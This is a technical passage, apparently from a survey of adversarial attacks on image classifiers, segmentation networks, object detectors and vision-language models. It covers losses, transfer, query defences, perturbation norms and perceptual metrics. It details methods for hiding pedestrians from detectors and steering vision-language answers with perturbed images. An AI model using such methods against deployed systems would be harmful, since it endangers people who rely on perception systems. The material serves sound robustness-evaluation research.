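Plain gradient search did much worse. At 4/255 it fooled the surrogate every time but the three other networks only 2.8% of the time. It fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, even though the surrogate had the same architecture. A shared architecture is evidently not enough for an attack to transfer if the two models have learned to rely on different features.

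Wang and colleagues found far more transfer between purifiers. A purifier is meant to clean an image before it reaches the classifier, for example by blurring it, compressing it or regenerating it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The attacker computed perturbations through one light diffusion purifier followed by a ResNet-50, then applied them to eight other purifiers. They succeeded 58.0% to 96.2% of the time, with an average of 79.5%. The published average of 80.4% also includes the classifier with no purifier. Perturbations computed on the classifier alone had succeeded against four of the five diffusion purifiers only 5% to 6% of the time.

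But every purifier was paired with the same ResNet-50, so the attacker had an exact copy of the victim's classifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable. When they used a simple blur as the surrogate purifier, the attack succeeded only 7.4% to 13.2% of the time against the same four diffusion purifiers. This is good evidence that the diffusion purifiers share weaknesses, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work against a purifier paired with an unknown classifier.

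The paper's broader claim is that breaching one defence exposes its whole family, but the evidence is much weaker for defences other than purification. Among four adversarially trained classifiers, perturbations transferred 5.8% of the time on average. Direct white-box attacks on these classifiers succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time, so fewer perturbations could transfer, but most that worked on one model still failed on the others.

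### Query limits and noisy outputs

An operator can make querying harder by charging for it, capping the number of images per user or watching for suspicious series of queries. Query-based attacks submit many near-copies of one picture, and a defence called Blacklight looks for these copies. In tests by Liu and colleagues with 100 queries allowed, Blacklight caught every run of HopSkipJump and ADBA, and 76.5% of runs of their own attack. When they added random noise to each query, successive images no longer matched closely enough, and Blacklight caught no runs. The attack succeeded on 43% of images.

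Noisy or rounded outputs harm gradient estimation most, because it depends on tiny differences. In the linear model from earlier, with weights of 0.01, moving one colour value up by 1/255 and then down by 1/255 gives two scores that differ by about 0.00008. This difference disappears if the service rounds to three decimals. If the service instead adds random noise of typical size 0.01 to every score, the estimated slope will typically be off by about 1.8, or 180 times its true value. The attacker would have to repeat the measurement more than 30,000 times to reduce the error to the size of the slope. Changing many values together, as NES does, produces larger differences and is less affected.

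Random search is instead vulnerable to a single reading that is too good by chance. Square Attack compares each result with the best so far, so after such a reading it can keep rejecting real improvements.

Randomness in a model can mislead HopSkipJump, although Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to cope better with models that contain random elements. HopSkipJump measures right at the boundary, where a random model is most likely to give different answers to the same image. A single wrong answer early in a binary search sends the search into the wrong half of the interval. *PopSkipJump* adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers vary at random.

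### Why a failed black-box attack proves little

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and with a black-box attack it can be far too high. On the ResNet-50 in the table above, HopSkipJump with 5,000 queries failed on 79% of the images, while two other label-only attacks with the same number of queries and the same budget succeeded on all of them.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report an even larger spread on a single model. They attacked a digit classifier that had been adversarially trained against small changes to every pixel, using a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead. Each black-box attack could see the model's scores and had 10,000 queries per image. Robust accuracy was 94.9% under SignHunter, 75.8% under SimBA, 32.4% under Bandits and 2.4% under Square Attack, so a test with SignHunter alone would have made the model look nearly invulnerable.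 SignHunter did so badly because it tries only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, which are a tiny part of what the length limit allows.

White-box attacks can also make a model look more robust than it is. On that same classifier, gradient search with 100 random starting points left 36.0% of the digits correctly classified, far more than Square Attack did. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless for search although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Brendel and colleagues showed this with defensive distillation, a training method that pushes a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss vanishes. A one-step gradient attack failed completely against a distilled digit classifier, but Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, needed perturbations only slightly larger than for an ordinary network.

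The best estimate of robust accuracy is therefore the lowest figure that any attack achieves, white-box or black-box. The estimate is most convincing when attacks with different weaknesses produce similar figures. This happened with an adversarially trained digit classifier that researchers have attacked since 2017. Roith and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 88.0% under the best white-box attack in their comparison, 88.25% under Square Attack and 88.53% under their own consensus method, which used up to a million queries per image.

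## Which mistake the attack seeks, and the loss that expresses it

An attack's loss should measure how close the model is to the mistake the attacker wants. A badly chosen loss can stall the search and make a fragile model look robust.

### Four kinds of specificity

Assion and colleagues consider attacks on a car's segmentation network and divide the attackers' aims into four kinds. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants as many pixels as possible to be misclassified, no matter which wrong classes they receive. With a static target, the network must produce one fixed output, such as an empty street, whatever the camera records. With a dynamic target, one class, such as pedestrians, disappears from the output and everything else stays the same. A confusing target keeps every object in the output but changes the size or position of some. If the pedestrians shrink, for example, the car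 may judge them to be farther away than they are.

Suppose the network correctly labels a row of eight pixels as two of road, four of pedestrian and two of pavement.

| Specificity | Wanted labels for the row |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | Any wrong label, in as many pixels as possible |
| Static target | 8 road, and the same for every other image |
| Dynamic target | 4 road, 4 pavement |
| Confusing target | 3 road, 2 pedestrian, 3 pavement |

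An attacker with a static target draws the wanted output once. Dynamic and confusing targets depend on the image, so the attacker edits the network's own output for the unchanged image, either filling the pedestrians' pixels with neighbouring labels or redrawing the pedestrians at another size. This avoids labelling the image by hand. The edited outputs are also harder to detect because they show a plausible street, whereas a system that reports the same empty street in every frame would soon look broken.

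An ordinary classifier gives each image a single label, so the attacker has no other outputs to preserve. The attacker can aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Some wrong labels are much easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. They regard an untargeted attack as faster but often less accurate than running a targeted attack for each wrong class and keeping the smallest perturbation.

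### From an aim to a loss

In the general form given earlier, a targeted attacker lowers the training loss for the target output t, loss(F(x + δ), t), while an untargeted attacker raises the loss on the correct output. Static, dynamic and confusing targets differ only in the choice of t.

In segmentation, the attack averages the loss over all pixels, including those that should keep their labels. If pedestrians cover 2% of a street scene, the other 98% of the terms penalise changes to labels elsewhere in the scene.

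The attacker can maximise any function that is highest where the model makes the wanted mistake and that the search can climb. It doesn't have to be the training loss. Three such functions are common for classifiers. In the table, y is the correct class, t is the target, z(i) is the logit of class i and p(i) is its probability. m(y) is the largest logit among all classes except y, and m(t) is the largest among all classes except t. s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the logits sorted from largest to smallest. Each entry is a function for the attacker to maximise.

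| Loss | For any wrong label | For the label t |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p(y) | ln p(t) |
| Logit margin | m(y) − z(y) | z(t) − m(t) |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | (m(y) − z(y)) / (s₁ − s₃) | (z(t) − z(y)) / (s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2) |

The logit margin comes from Carlini and Wagner, who used the targeted form. It is positive exactly when t has the largest logit. They also capped the margin at κ, so increasing it further does not improve the loss. With κ at zero, changing the label to t is enough, while a larger κ directs the search toward perturbations that make the model misclassify the image confidently.

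"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" describes an attack that minimises size(δ) + c · f(x + δ), where f measures the distance from success and the constant c weighs it against the size of the change. It bases f on logits rather than probabilities because the same c has to work throughout the search. Along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability barely moves at first and then rises sharply. If f depends directly on the probability, c must be enormous to start the search and is then far too large once the probability begins to rise, so the search moves quickly towards the target and does little to limit the size of the change. For one such objective, based on how far the target's probability p(t) falls short of 0.5, c averaged a million.

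*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) gives the same reason for preferring logits and reports that an attack using the logit margin succeeded on every image against two small CIFAR-10 networks.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced DLR, which divides the margin by s₁ − s₃, the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. For a correctly classified image, the untargeted form lies between −1 and 0, and it turns positive when the label changes. In a targeted attack, the same denominator would give a target in third place a score of exactly −1 however the logits changed, leaving the search no gradient to follow. The targeted form therefore replaces s₃ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, which requires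 at least four classes.

An attacker can also use a targeted loss for an untargeted aim. In their test suite, Croce and Hein run targeted DLR against nine wrong classes and count any success.

### Why rescaled logits can make a model look robust

If a three-class classifier gives logits of 10, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct, that class has a probability of about 0.9995. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is p(y) − 1, so its size is about 0.0005. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the order of the classes or the label of any image, but it reduces the size of the gradient to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

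| Logits | Size of the cross-entropy gradient on the correct logit | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.46 | −0.8 | −0.89 |
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.0005 | −8 | −0.89 |
| 100, 20, 10 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | −80 | −0.89 |

Many attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient harms them only if it rounds to zero. Computers usually keep about seven significant digits, so a probability that differs from 1 only in the thirty-fifth decimal place rounds to 1, and the gradient on the correct logit becomes exactly zero. The gradients on the other logits are tiny too, and may round to zero during backpropagation to the pixels. If they do, the attack leaves the image unchanged and the tester records a failure.

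Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of a gradient attack with the cross-entropy loss and a budget of 0.031 per colour value, first on the original model and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, without changing any of the model's decisions.

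Defensive distillation, a case of gradient masking, has this effect. During training, the developer divides the logits by a constant before computing the probabilities, and the network learns larger logits to compensate. The division stops when training ends, but the large logits remain. According to Carlini and Wagner, earlier attacks succeeded against distilled networks only 0.5% of the time, but their own attacks found an adversarial example for every image.

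The margin avoids the problem in the table because its gradient is always −1 on the correct logit and +1 on the runner-up. In principle, a model could still make the margin ineffective by multiplying its logits by a tiny number, which would shrink every gradient that reaches the pixels. DLR cancels any such factor. Targeted cross-entropy also avoids the problem at the start of a search. With logits of 10, 2 and 1 and the second class as the target, its gradient on the target's logit is 0.9997. None of these losses helps if the gradient disappears deeper inside the network, such as in a step that rounds the image.

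### Segmentation: pixels that are already wrong

A segmentation attack may have to change more than 100,000 labels with one perturbation. Average cross-entropy over all pixels is a poor loss for this because the attack can keep improving it on pixels whose labels have already changed, without changing any others.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 at one pixel, which it labels correctly, and 0.01 at another, which it already mislabels. The gradients on their correct logits have sizes 0.01 and 0.99, so the second pixel counts about 99 times as much in the search, although making it more wrong achieves nothing. In classification, a larger gradient on a mislabeled input is harmless because the image has only one label, and the attacker can stop once it changes.

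Plain cross-entropy attacks on segmentation therefore needed very many steps, and Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, say that early studies fostered the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, proposed to split the loss into two parts:

(1 − λ) · (loss of correct pixels) + λ · (loss of wrong pixels).

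In step k of K, the weight λ on the fooled pixels is (k − 1)/(2K). In an attack of 100 steps, λ is 0 in the first step, 0.25 in step 51 and 0.495 in the last, so the loss counts only the correctly labelled pixels at first and weights both groups almost equally by the end. Keeping λ at zero throughout works badly because the loss then leaves out the fooled pixels, and some return to the correct label.

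Dividing pixels into right and wrong makes a pixel's weight jump when its predicted label changes. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) instead multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between its class probabilities and the correct answer, written as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the first of three classes is correct, a pixel with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gets a weight of about 1.00, and one with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 gets about 0.12. For a targeted attack, the weight is one minus the similarity to the target, so pixels still far from the target get more weight. The method also suits tasks without a sharp line between right and wrong, such as optical flow, where a network estimates how each point moves between two video frames.

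*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) tried two other remedies, masked cross-entropy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Masked cross-entropy drops misclassified pixels from the loss, which focuses the search on the remaining pixels but risks the drift that Gu and colleagues describe. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Its gradient approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so misclassified pixels lose their influence without a mask.

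Matyasko and colleagues made the weighting adjustable. Their loss for a pixel is

(1 − p(y)^(1−q)) / (1 − q),

which approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p(y)^(1−q). At q = −2 the multiplier is p(y)³, or 0.73 for a pixel whose correct class has probability 0.9 and 0.001 for one at 0.1. They raise q from −2 to 1 during the attack, so the emphasis moves from confidently correct pixels towards doubtful ones.

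They then compared six losses in white-box, untargeted attacks that all took 300 steps from one random start and used the same rule for choosing step sizes. The table shows the percentage of pixels that one of their seven networks still labelled correctly under each attack. This network was adversarially trained for PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and labels 92.7% of pixels correctly without an attack.

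| Loss | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0 | 77.2 | 53.1 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 | 73.0 | 35.9 |
| CosPGD | 88.8 | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7 | 74.0 | 38.4 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 | 73.8 | 31.5 |
| Matyasko and colleagues | 88.7 | 72.8 | 30.7 |

At 4/255, the choice of loss hardly matters. At 12/255, testing with plain cross-entropy makes the network look 22 percentage points more robust than testing with the best loss, the widest gap in the comparison of 21 networks and budgets. Most of the gain comes from dropping plain cross-entropy. The 0.8-point difference between masked cross-entropy and the new loss is too small to mean much with a single random start.

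A fair comparison of losses requires equal conditions. Croce and colleagues had reported that CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correct, compared with 34.6% in the table, for what appears to be the same network and budget. But they used an improved search procedure for their own losses and not for CosPGD, so their comparison mixed the effect of the loss with that of the search.

### Which pixels count

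Even an untargeted attacker, who wants as many errors as possible, has to choose how to count them. Pixel accuracy weights all pixels equally, so large areas such as road and background dominate it. The other usual measure, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is computed for each class first. It divides the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class by the number that belong to the class in the ground truth or in the network's output. It then averages these ratios over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

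An attacker cannot optimise mIoU one image at a time because it depends on the whole test set. Croce and colleagues therefore attack the average accuracy per class, which is an upper bound on mIoU. They divide each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels in its class. If a dataset has 100 times as many road pixels as pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel gets 100 times the weight of a road pixel.

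In practice, the loss that lowers pixel accuracy more can lower mIoU less. On Croce and colleagues' adversarially trained VOC network at 12/255, the ordinary masked loss left 31.5% of pixels correct and an mIoU of 10.3%. The class-balanced version left more pixels correct, 36.9%, but cut mIoU to 6.7%. Their ensemble, SEA, attacks each image with both of these losses and with Jensen–Shannon, then keeps the most damaging result for the chosen measure. It reduced pixel accuracy to 28.1% and mIoU to 5.5%.

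Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, extended the idea to ten attacks, including one that looks for the smallest perturbation that mislabels 99% of the pixels. No attack was best against every model. They also found that small objects were often easy to attack even where large ones were not. One VOC network, trained only on adversarial examples, still labelled 39.25% of pixels correctly at 8/255. Most of this apparent robustness came from the background, which would matter least to a driver or a robot. Without background pixels, the figure was 8.15%.

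### Detection: hiding, inventing and mislabelling objects

An object detector first generates many candidate boxes, each with a position, a size, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and a set of class probabilities. It then discards candidates with low scores, merges those that overlap heavily in most designs, and returns the remaining boxes. The attacker can interfere with any of these quantities.

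The loss used to train the detector YOLOv3 adds up errors in objectness, position and class. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this loss to express three aims. To hide objects, the attacker minimises the loss with an empty list as the target output. Only the objectness terms remain, and they fall as every candidate's objectness score approaches zero. To invent objects, the attacker maximises the loss on the detector's original output. To mislabel objects, the attacker keeps the original boxes, swaps in wrong classes and minimises the loss.

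*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes a later version that matches the loss terms more closely to the attack's aim, using only the objectness term to invent objects. Attacks that hide objects can use other terms too, because a candidate survives only if its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability is large enough, and lowering either one enough removes it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) lists eight patch attacks, of which some lower objectness, some lower the class score and some lower the product of the two.

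These aims partly match Assion's categories. Hiding everything is a static target, hiding only the pedestrians is a dynamic one, and moving or resizing boxes is a confusing one. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an aim that fits none of them, which is to delay the system, with little regard for the labels it outputs. The attacker creates so many false candidate boxes that sorting out the overlaps takes too long for a system that must respond in real time.

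The usual measure of a detector's performance, mean average precision (mAP), merges all these errors into one number. In 2020, Chow and colleagues reduced a YOLOv3 detector's mAP on VOC from 83.43% to 0.31% by hiding objects and to 1.41% by inventing them. Both attacks took ten steps and could change each colour value by at most 0.031. The two scores are similar even though the detector reports nothing under the first attack and reports objects everywhere under the second.

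Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, directly measures how well an attack hides objects. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports it for an attack that hides pedestrians from roadside cameras. The researchers computed the adversarial pattern with full access to YOLOv2, an old detector, and tested it on newer detectors that they hadn't used to compute it. Recall fell to 63.81% on YOLOv8n and 67.05% on YOLOv10n, while three older patterns left it above 95%. The overall score for YOLOv8n, 75.28%, combines recall with precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and implies a precision of about 92%. YOLOv8n therefore missed over a third of the pedestrians but reported few who weren't there, which was the attack's goal.

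Other attacks make a detector both miss real objects and report false ones. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a patch for radar images made a detector miss 41.3% of the objects and report about one false object per image. Attacks that only invent objects need a different measure. *DisPatch* (2025) uses 873 photographs of real scenes, each containing a printed patch optimised to make detectors report an object that isn't there. Some patches are designed to produce a false object of any class, and others one of a particular class. The evaluation counts the patch as the correct object, so a high mAP means the attack worked.

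### Vision-language models: matching embeddings

A vision-language model takes in a picture and text, and typically answers in text. Its image encoder turns the picture into one or more vectors, called embeddings, which the language part of the model uses to produce its answer. An attacker can target the answer or the embeddings.

When the attack targets the final answer, the objective resembles targeted cross-entropy in classification. The attacker chooses a text and makes the model more likely to produce it by increasing the sum of the log probabilities of its successive words or parts of words. As in segmentation, the output has many parts, and the attack can put too much effort into the easy ones at the expense of the hard ones.

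For the embedding, let E(x) be the encoder's vector for image x, and let e be the vector of something else, such as a different photograph. A targeted attacker maximises

cos(E(x + δ), e),

the cosine similarity between the two vectors. A picture of a dog may then have nearly the same embedding as a picture of a bus. Some encoders come with a matching text encoder, trained so that a picture and its description receive similar vectors, and in that case e can come from a written phrase. An untargeted attacker minimises cos(E(x + δ), E(x)), which pushes the embedding away from its original position in any direction.

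The attacker needs only the encoder to compute this objective, so a public encoder can serve as a surrogate for a larger system that uses the same or a similar one. The objective does not depend on the user's question, so one perturbation may affect many different answers. But a close match between embeddings does not determine what the model will write, because the answer also depends on the question and on details that a single similarity score may not capture. The attacker therefore still has to check the model's output.

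## How much the image may change, and how change is measured

The loss expresses the mistake an attacker wants. An attack also needs a limit on how far the changed image may stray from the original, and most researchers set that limit with an Lp norm of the perturbation δ:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over all colour values and p is at least 1. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change comes to dominate the sum, and the L∞ norm is simply the largest change to any one value. L0 is the number of values that change at all. Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same, but the name has stuck. Some researchers count changed pixels instead of changed colour values, which can make L0 up to three times smaller.

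### What each norm does to a picture

Suppose the loss depends on three colour values, with gradient entries of 3, 1 and −2, and the linear approximation holds. The table shows the perturbation that raises the loss most under each limit, and how such perturbations tend to look on a photograph.

| Limit | Best perturbation | On a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ at most 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | Faint static everywhere |
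| L2 at most 0.1 | 0.080, 0.027, −0.053 | An uneven pattern, strongest where the model is most sensitive |
| L1 at most 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0 | A few strong specks |
| L0 at most 1 | As much as possible, 0, 0 | Isolated pixels of any colour |

L1 attacks on real images spread their changes over more values than the example suggests, because each value must stay between 0 and 1 and the gradient changes as the image does. They still tend to make a few large changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether those large changes are necessary. They kept the L1 budget, added a cap on the change to any single value, and reran three L1 attacks on ordinarily trained models. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest change typically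 shrank by 80%. One attack's success rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50 fell only from 89.0% to 85.0% when no value could change by more than 4/255. The cap has to apply during the search, when the attack can still use the budget on other values. Trimming a finished perturbation lowered success by up to 88 percentage points more. Results varied more on adversarially trained models.

A perturbation within an L1 budget may consist of specks or of something fainter and broader. The p in an Lp norm also doesn't have to be a whole number. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tried values from 1 to 2 on four image collections and found that p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly. They measured both properties with formulas, so the result describes the shape of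 the perturbations and is only indirect evidence of how visible they are.

### What 8/255 amounts to in the other norms

If an attack moves each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or about 0.0314, the L1 norm of the perturbation is 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4, and the L2 norm is √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

| Perturbation of a 32 × 32 colour image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
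| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value moves by 0.0013 | 3,072 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.0013 |

In L2, faint static over the whole picture is as large as one glaring pixel.

For L∞, the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. On ImageNet, many researchers use 4/255, the level that the victim model in Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues' *SCOOTER* (2025) was trained to withstand. For L1, Shirian and colleagues used a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. The static in the first row is 24 times this L1 budget for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, as in the last row, an L1 budget of 4 changes each value by a third of one step on the file's scale of 0 to 255. Saving the image in whole numbers erases that change, so an attacker with this budget has to concentrate it on fewer values. Robust accuracy at 8/255 in L∞ and at 4 in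 L1 therefore measures resistance to two very different attackers, and neither figure can be inferred from the other.

L1 and L2 norms also grow with image size. On a 224 × 224 photograph, a change of 8/255 everywhere has an L2 norm of 12.2 and an L1 norm of about 4,700, although it looks no stronger than on a thumbnail. An L∞ budget can stay the same when the image size changes, but the other budgets have to be set again.

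### Moving, recolouring and redrawing

Assion and colleagues have a separate category for changes that people overlook for reasons other than a small norm. Many of these attacks search over a different set of numbers, which a function turns into a new image, instead of adding δ to the original image.

| Kind of change | What the search varies | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Added perturbation | 3,072 colour changes, for a CIFAR-10 image | An Lp norm |
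| Flow field | 2,048 numbers, two for each pixel | Total variation |
| Rotation and translation | One angle and two shifts | A maximum for each |
| Colour change | Hue and saturation, or the colours of chosen regions | Fixed brightness, or a stock of natural colours |
| Wasserstein | How much brightness moves from each pixel to each other pixel | Amount moved times distance |
| Generative edit | The code from which a generative model draws the image | Closeness to the original's code or structure |

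**Flow fields.** A flow field f gives each pixel an arrow with a horizontal and a vertical part, and the attack shifts the picture along the arrows. Its total variation is

TV(f) = Σ Σ ‖f(i, j) − f(k, l)‖²,

where the first sum runs over all pixels (i, j) and the second over the four neighbours (k, l) of each. If the whole picture slides one pixel to the right, all arrows are equal and the total is 0. If one pixel moves by the same distance and its neighbours stay put, the total is 8, because each of the four differences counts twice. A low total means that neighbouring pixels move together, so edges bend instead of breaking up. Assion and colleagues put this penalty in place of the L∞ limit in Metzen's segmentation attack, and removed a pedestrian from the network's output for a street scene.

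**Rotations and translations.** An attacker has only three numbers to choose, an angle and two shifts, so can try a grid of combinations without using a gradient. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two published examples in which a slight rotation and shift caused a network to classify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. Although a person still sees the same dog and horse, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.8, and some values had moved by 0.87 or more. Training against L∞ perturbations doesn't prevent these errors, as *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out.

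**Colour changes.** The simplest colour attack, SemanticAdv, shifts each pixel's hue and saturation but not its brightness, so a search over two numbers may be enough. cAdv gives an existing colourisation model a few colour hints and searches for hints that lead to an error. Natural Color Fool divides the picture into regions such as sky or wall and recolours each with colours collected from real photographs.

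**Wasserstein distance.** This measure, also called earth mover's distance, treats brightness as earth and asks for the cheapest way to turn one picture into the other:

W(x, x′) = min Σ γ(a, b) · |a − b|,

where γ(a, b) is the amount moved from pixel a to pixel b and |a − b| is the distance between them. Moving one unit of brightness to the next pixel costs 1, and moving it ten pixels away costs 10. The L2 norm of the change is √2 in both cases. In this basic form, the two pictures must have the same total brightness. An attacker can search over the moves themselves, or keep searching over δ and limit its cost.

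**Generative edits.** Many image generators work from a compact code called a latent. The attacker finds the latent z₀ of the photograph, then searches for a nearby z from which the generator G produces a picture, G(z), that the classifier F gets wrong. A small step in z can alter a texture, an outline or a whole background, with no limit on how much any pixel changes. Several recent attacks do this with diffusion models. DiffAttack varies the latent and preserves the layout using the diffusion model's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to each other. ACA moves along a low-dimensional surface in the latent space. AdvPP samples images from the product of two probability distributions, one that is high for pictures the classifier gets wrong and one that is high for pictures close in meaning to the original. Some attacks limit the change to z with an Lp norm, as Fazlija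 and colleagues note, but the norm's relation to visible change is less clear in latent space than in pixel space.

### Scores meant to imitate the eye

An attacker can also keep δ and replace only the formula that judges it. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two pictures window by window. For windows u and v at the same position,

SSIM = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂)),

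where μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² the variance and σᵤᵥ the covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

In a flat grey window with brightness 0.5 and the usual c₂ of 0.0009, making every pixel brighter by 8/255 gives an SSIM of about 0.998. Moving each pixel up or down by 8/255 at random gives about 0.48, although all four norms are the same. In a heavily textured window whose standard deviation is 0.2, the same random noise gives about 0.99. This fits the everyday experience that noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel.

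SSIM also fails in some cases. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36 for the slightly rotated horse. When they pasted another actor's face into a portrait, the result scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the original portrait with noise.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) feeds both images through a trained neural network and adds up the differences between their internal activations, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A score of 0 means no difference. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for attacks at 8/255. Cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074, and saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the average was 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. *RAID* avoids calling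 even the smallest of these changes imperceptible, because a low score doesn't prove that people see nothing.

Neither score works as a hard limit in the way a norm does. After a step that goes too far, an attacker can easily bring δ back within an L∞ budget by trimming each value, but Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, point out that there is no such way to clip an image to a given SSIM or LPIPS. They therefore minimise

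1.3 · p(y) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM(x, x′)),

where p(y) is the model's confidence in the correct class. Their search variable is unusual too. They run ten existing attacks, average the resulting images, feed the average into another round, and search only for the weights in these averages. Against one robust CIFAR-100 model, Nafi and colleagues report a success rate of 99.8% and an SSIM of 0.94, compared with 79.1% and 0.83 for a diffusion attack called AdvAD. The advantage in SSIM is partly built in, because their search optimises SSIM.

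*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) replaces the distance formula with a person's judgement of candidate images generated by an evolutionary algorithm. This removes the need for a formula that imitates human vision, but the attack then requires a person's time for every picture.

### Do norms track what people see?

Sharif and colleagues asked whether a small norm is necessary for two images to look alike, and whether it is sufficient. The rotated horse already shows that it isn't necessary, because it looks like the original despite being far from it. To test whether it is sufficient, meaning that any two images within the budget look alike, they recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images using ten labels. One group saw unchanged images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images designed to mislead people as well as the network,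 at a comparable distance from the originals. The researchers made these images by editing handwritten digits by hand for the L0 test and, for the other two tests, by running gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs that lowered SSIM instead of raising it.

| Limit | Correct labels, unchanged images | Ordinary adversarial examples | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
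| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Limiting how much an image changes does not ensure that its correct label stays the same, and this problem is most serious for L0, which counts changed pixels. Changing about 35 of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit is enough to turn it into another digit. A model that keeps the original label is then wrong by human judgment, and adversarial training on such images with their original labels would teach it to make that mistake.

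The other two results are less relevant to current practice. An L∞ limit of 0.1 is about 26/255, more than three times the usual limit. Sharif and colleagues found no published L2 limit that keeps changes invisible to people, so they chose 6, which allows every value to change by about 28/255. They acknowledge that lower limits might be sufficient. They also stress that their results show what the norms permit, and that a particular attack within the same limit may still produce inconspicuous images.

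Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, studied much smaller changes. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until they could just notice it. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed all the attention checks. Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same Lp norm for every p. If one of these norms measured how noticeable a change is, people would notice both perturbations at the same strength. No choice of p can therefore explain the results for the cat, where people noticed changes to 288 red values at a median of 62 steps out of 255 when the values were scattered, but at 37 steps when they lay around the eyes.

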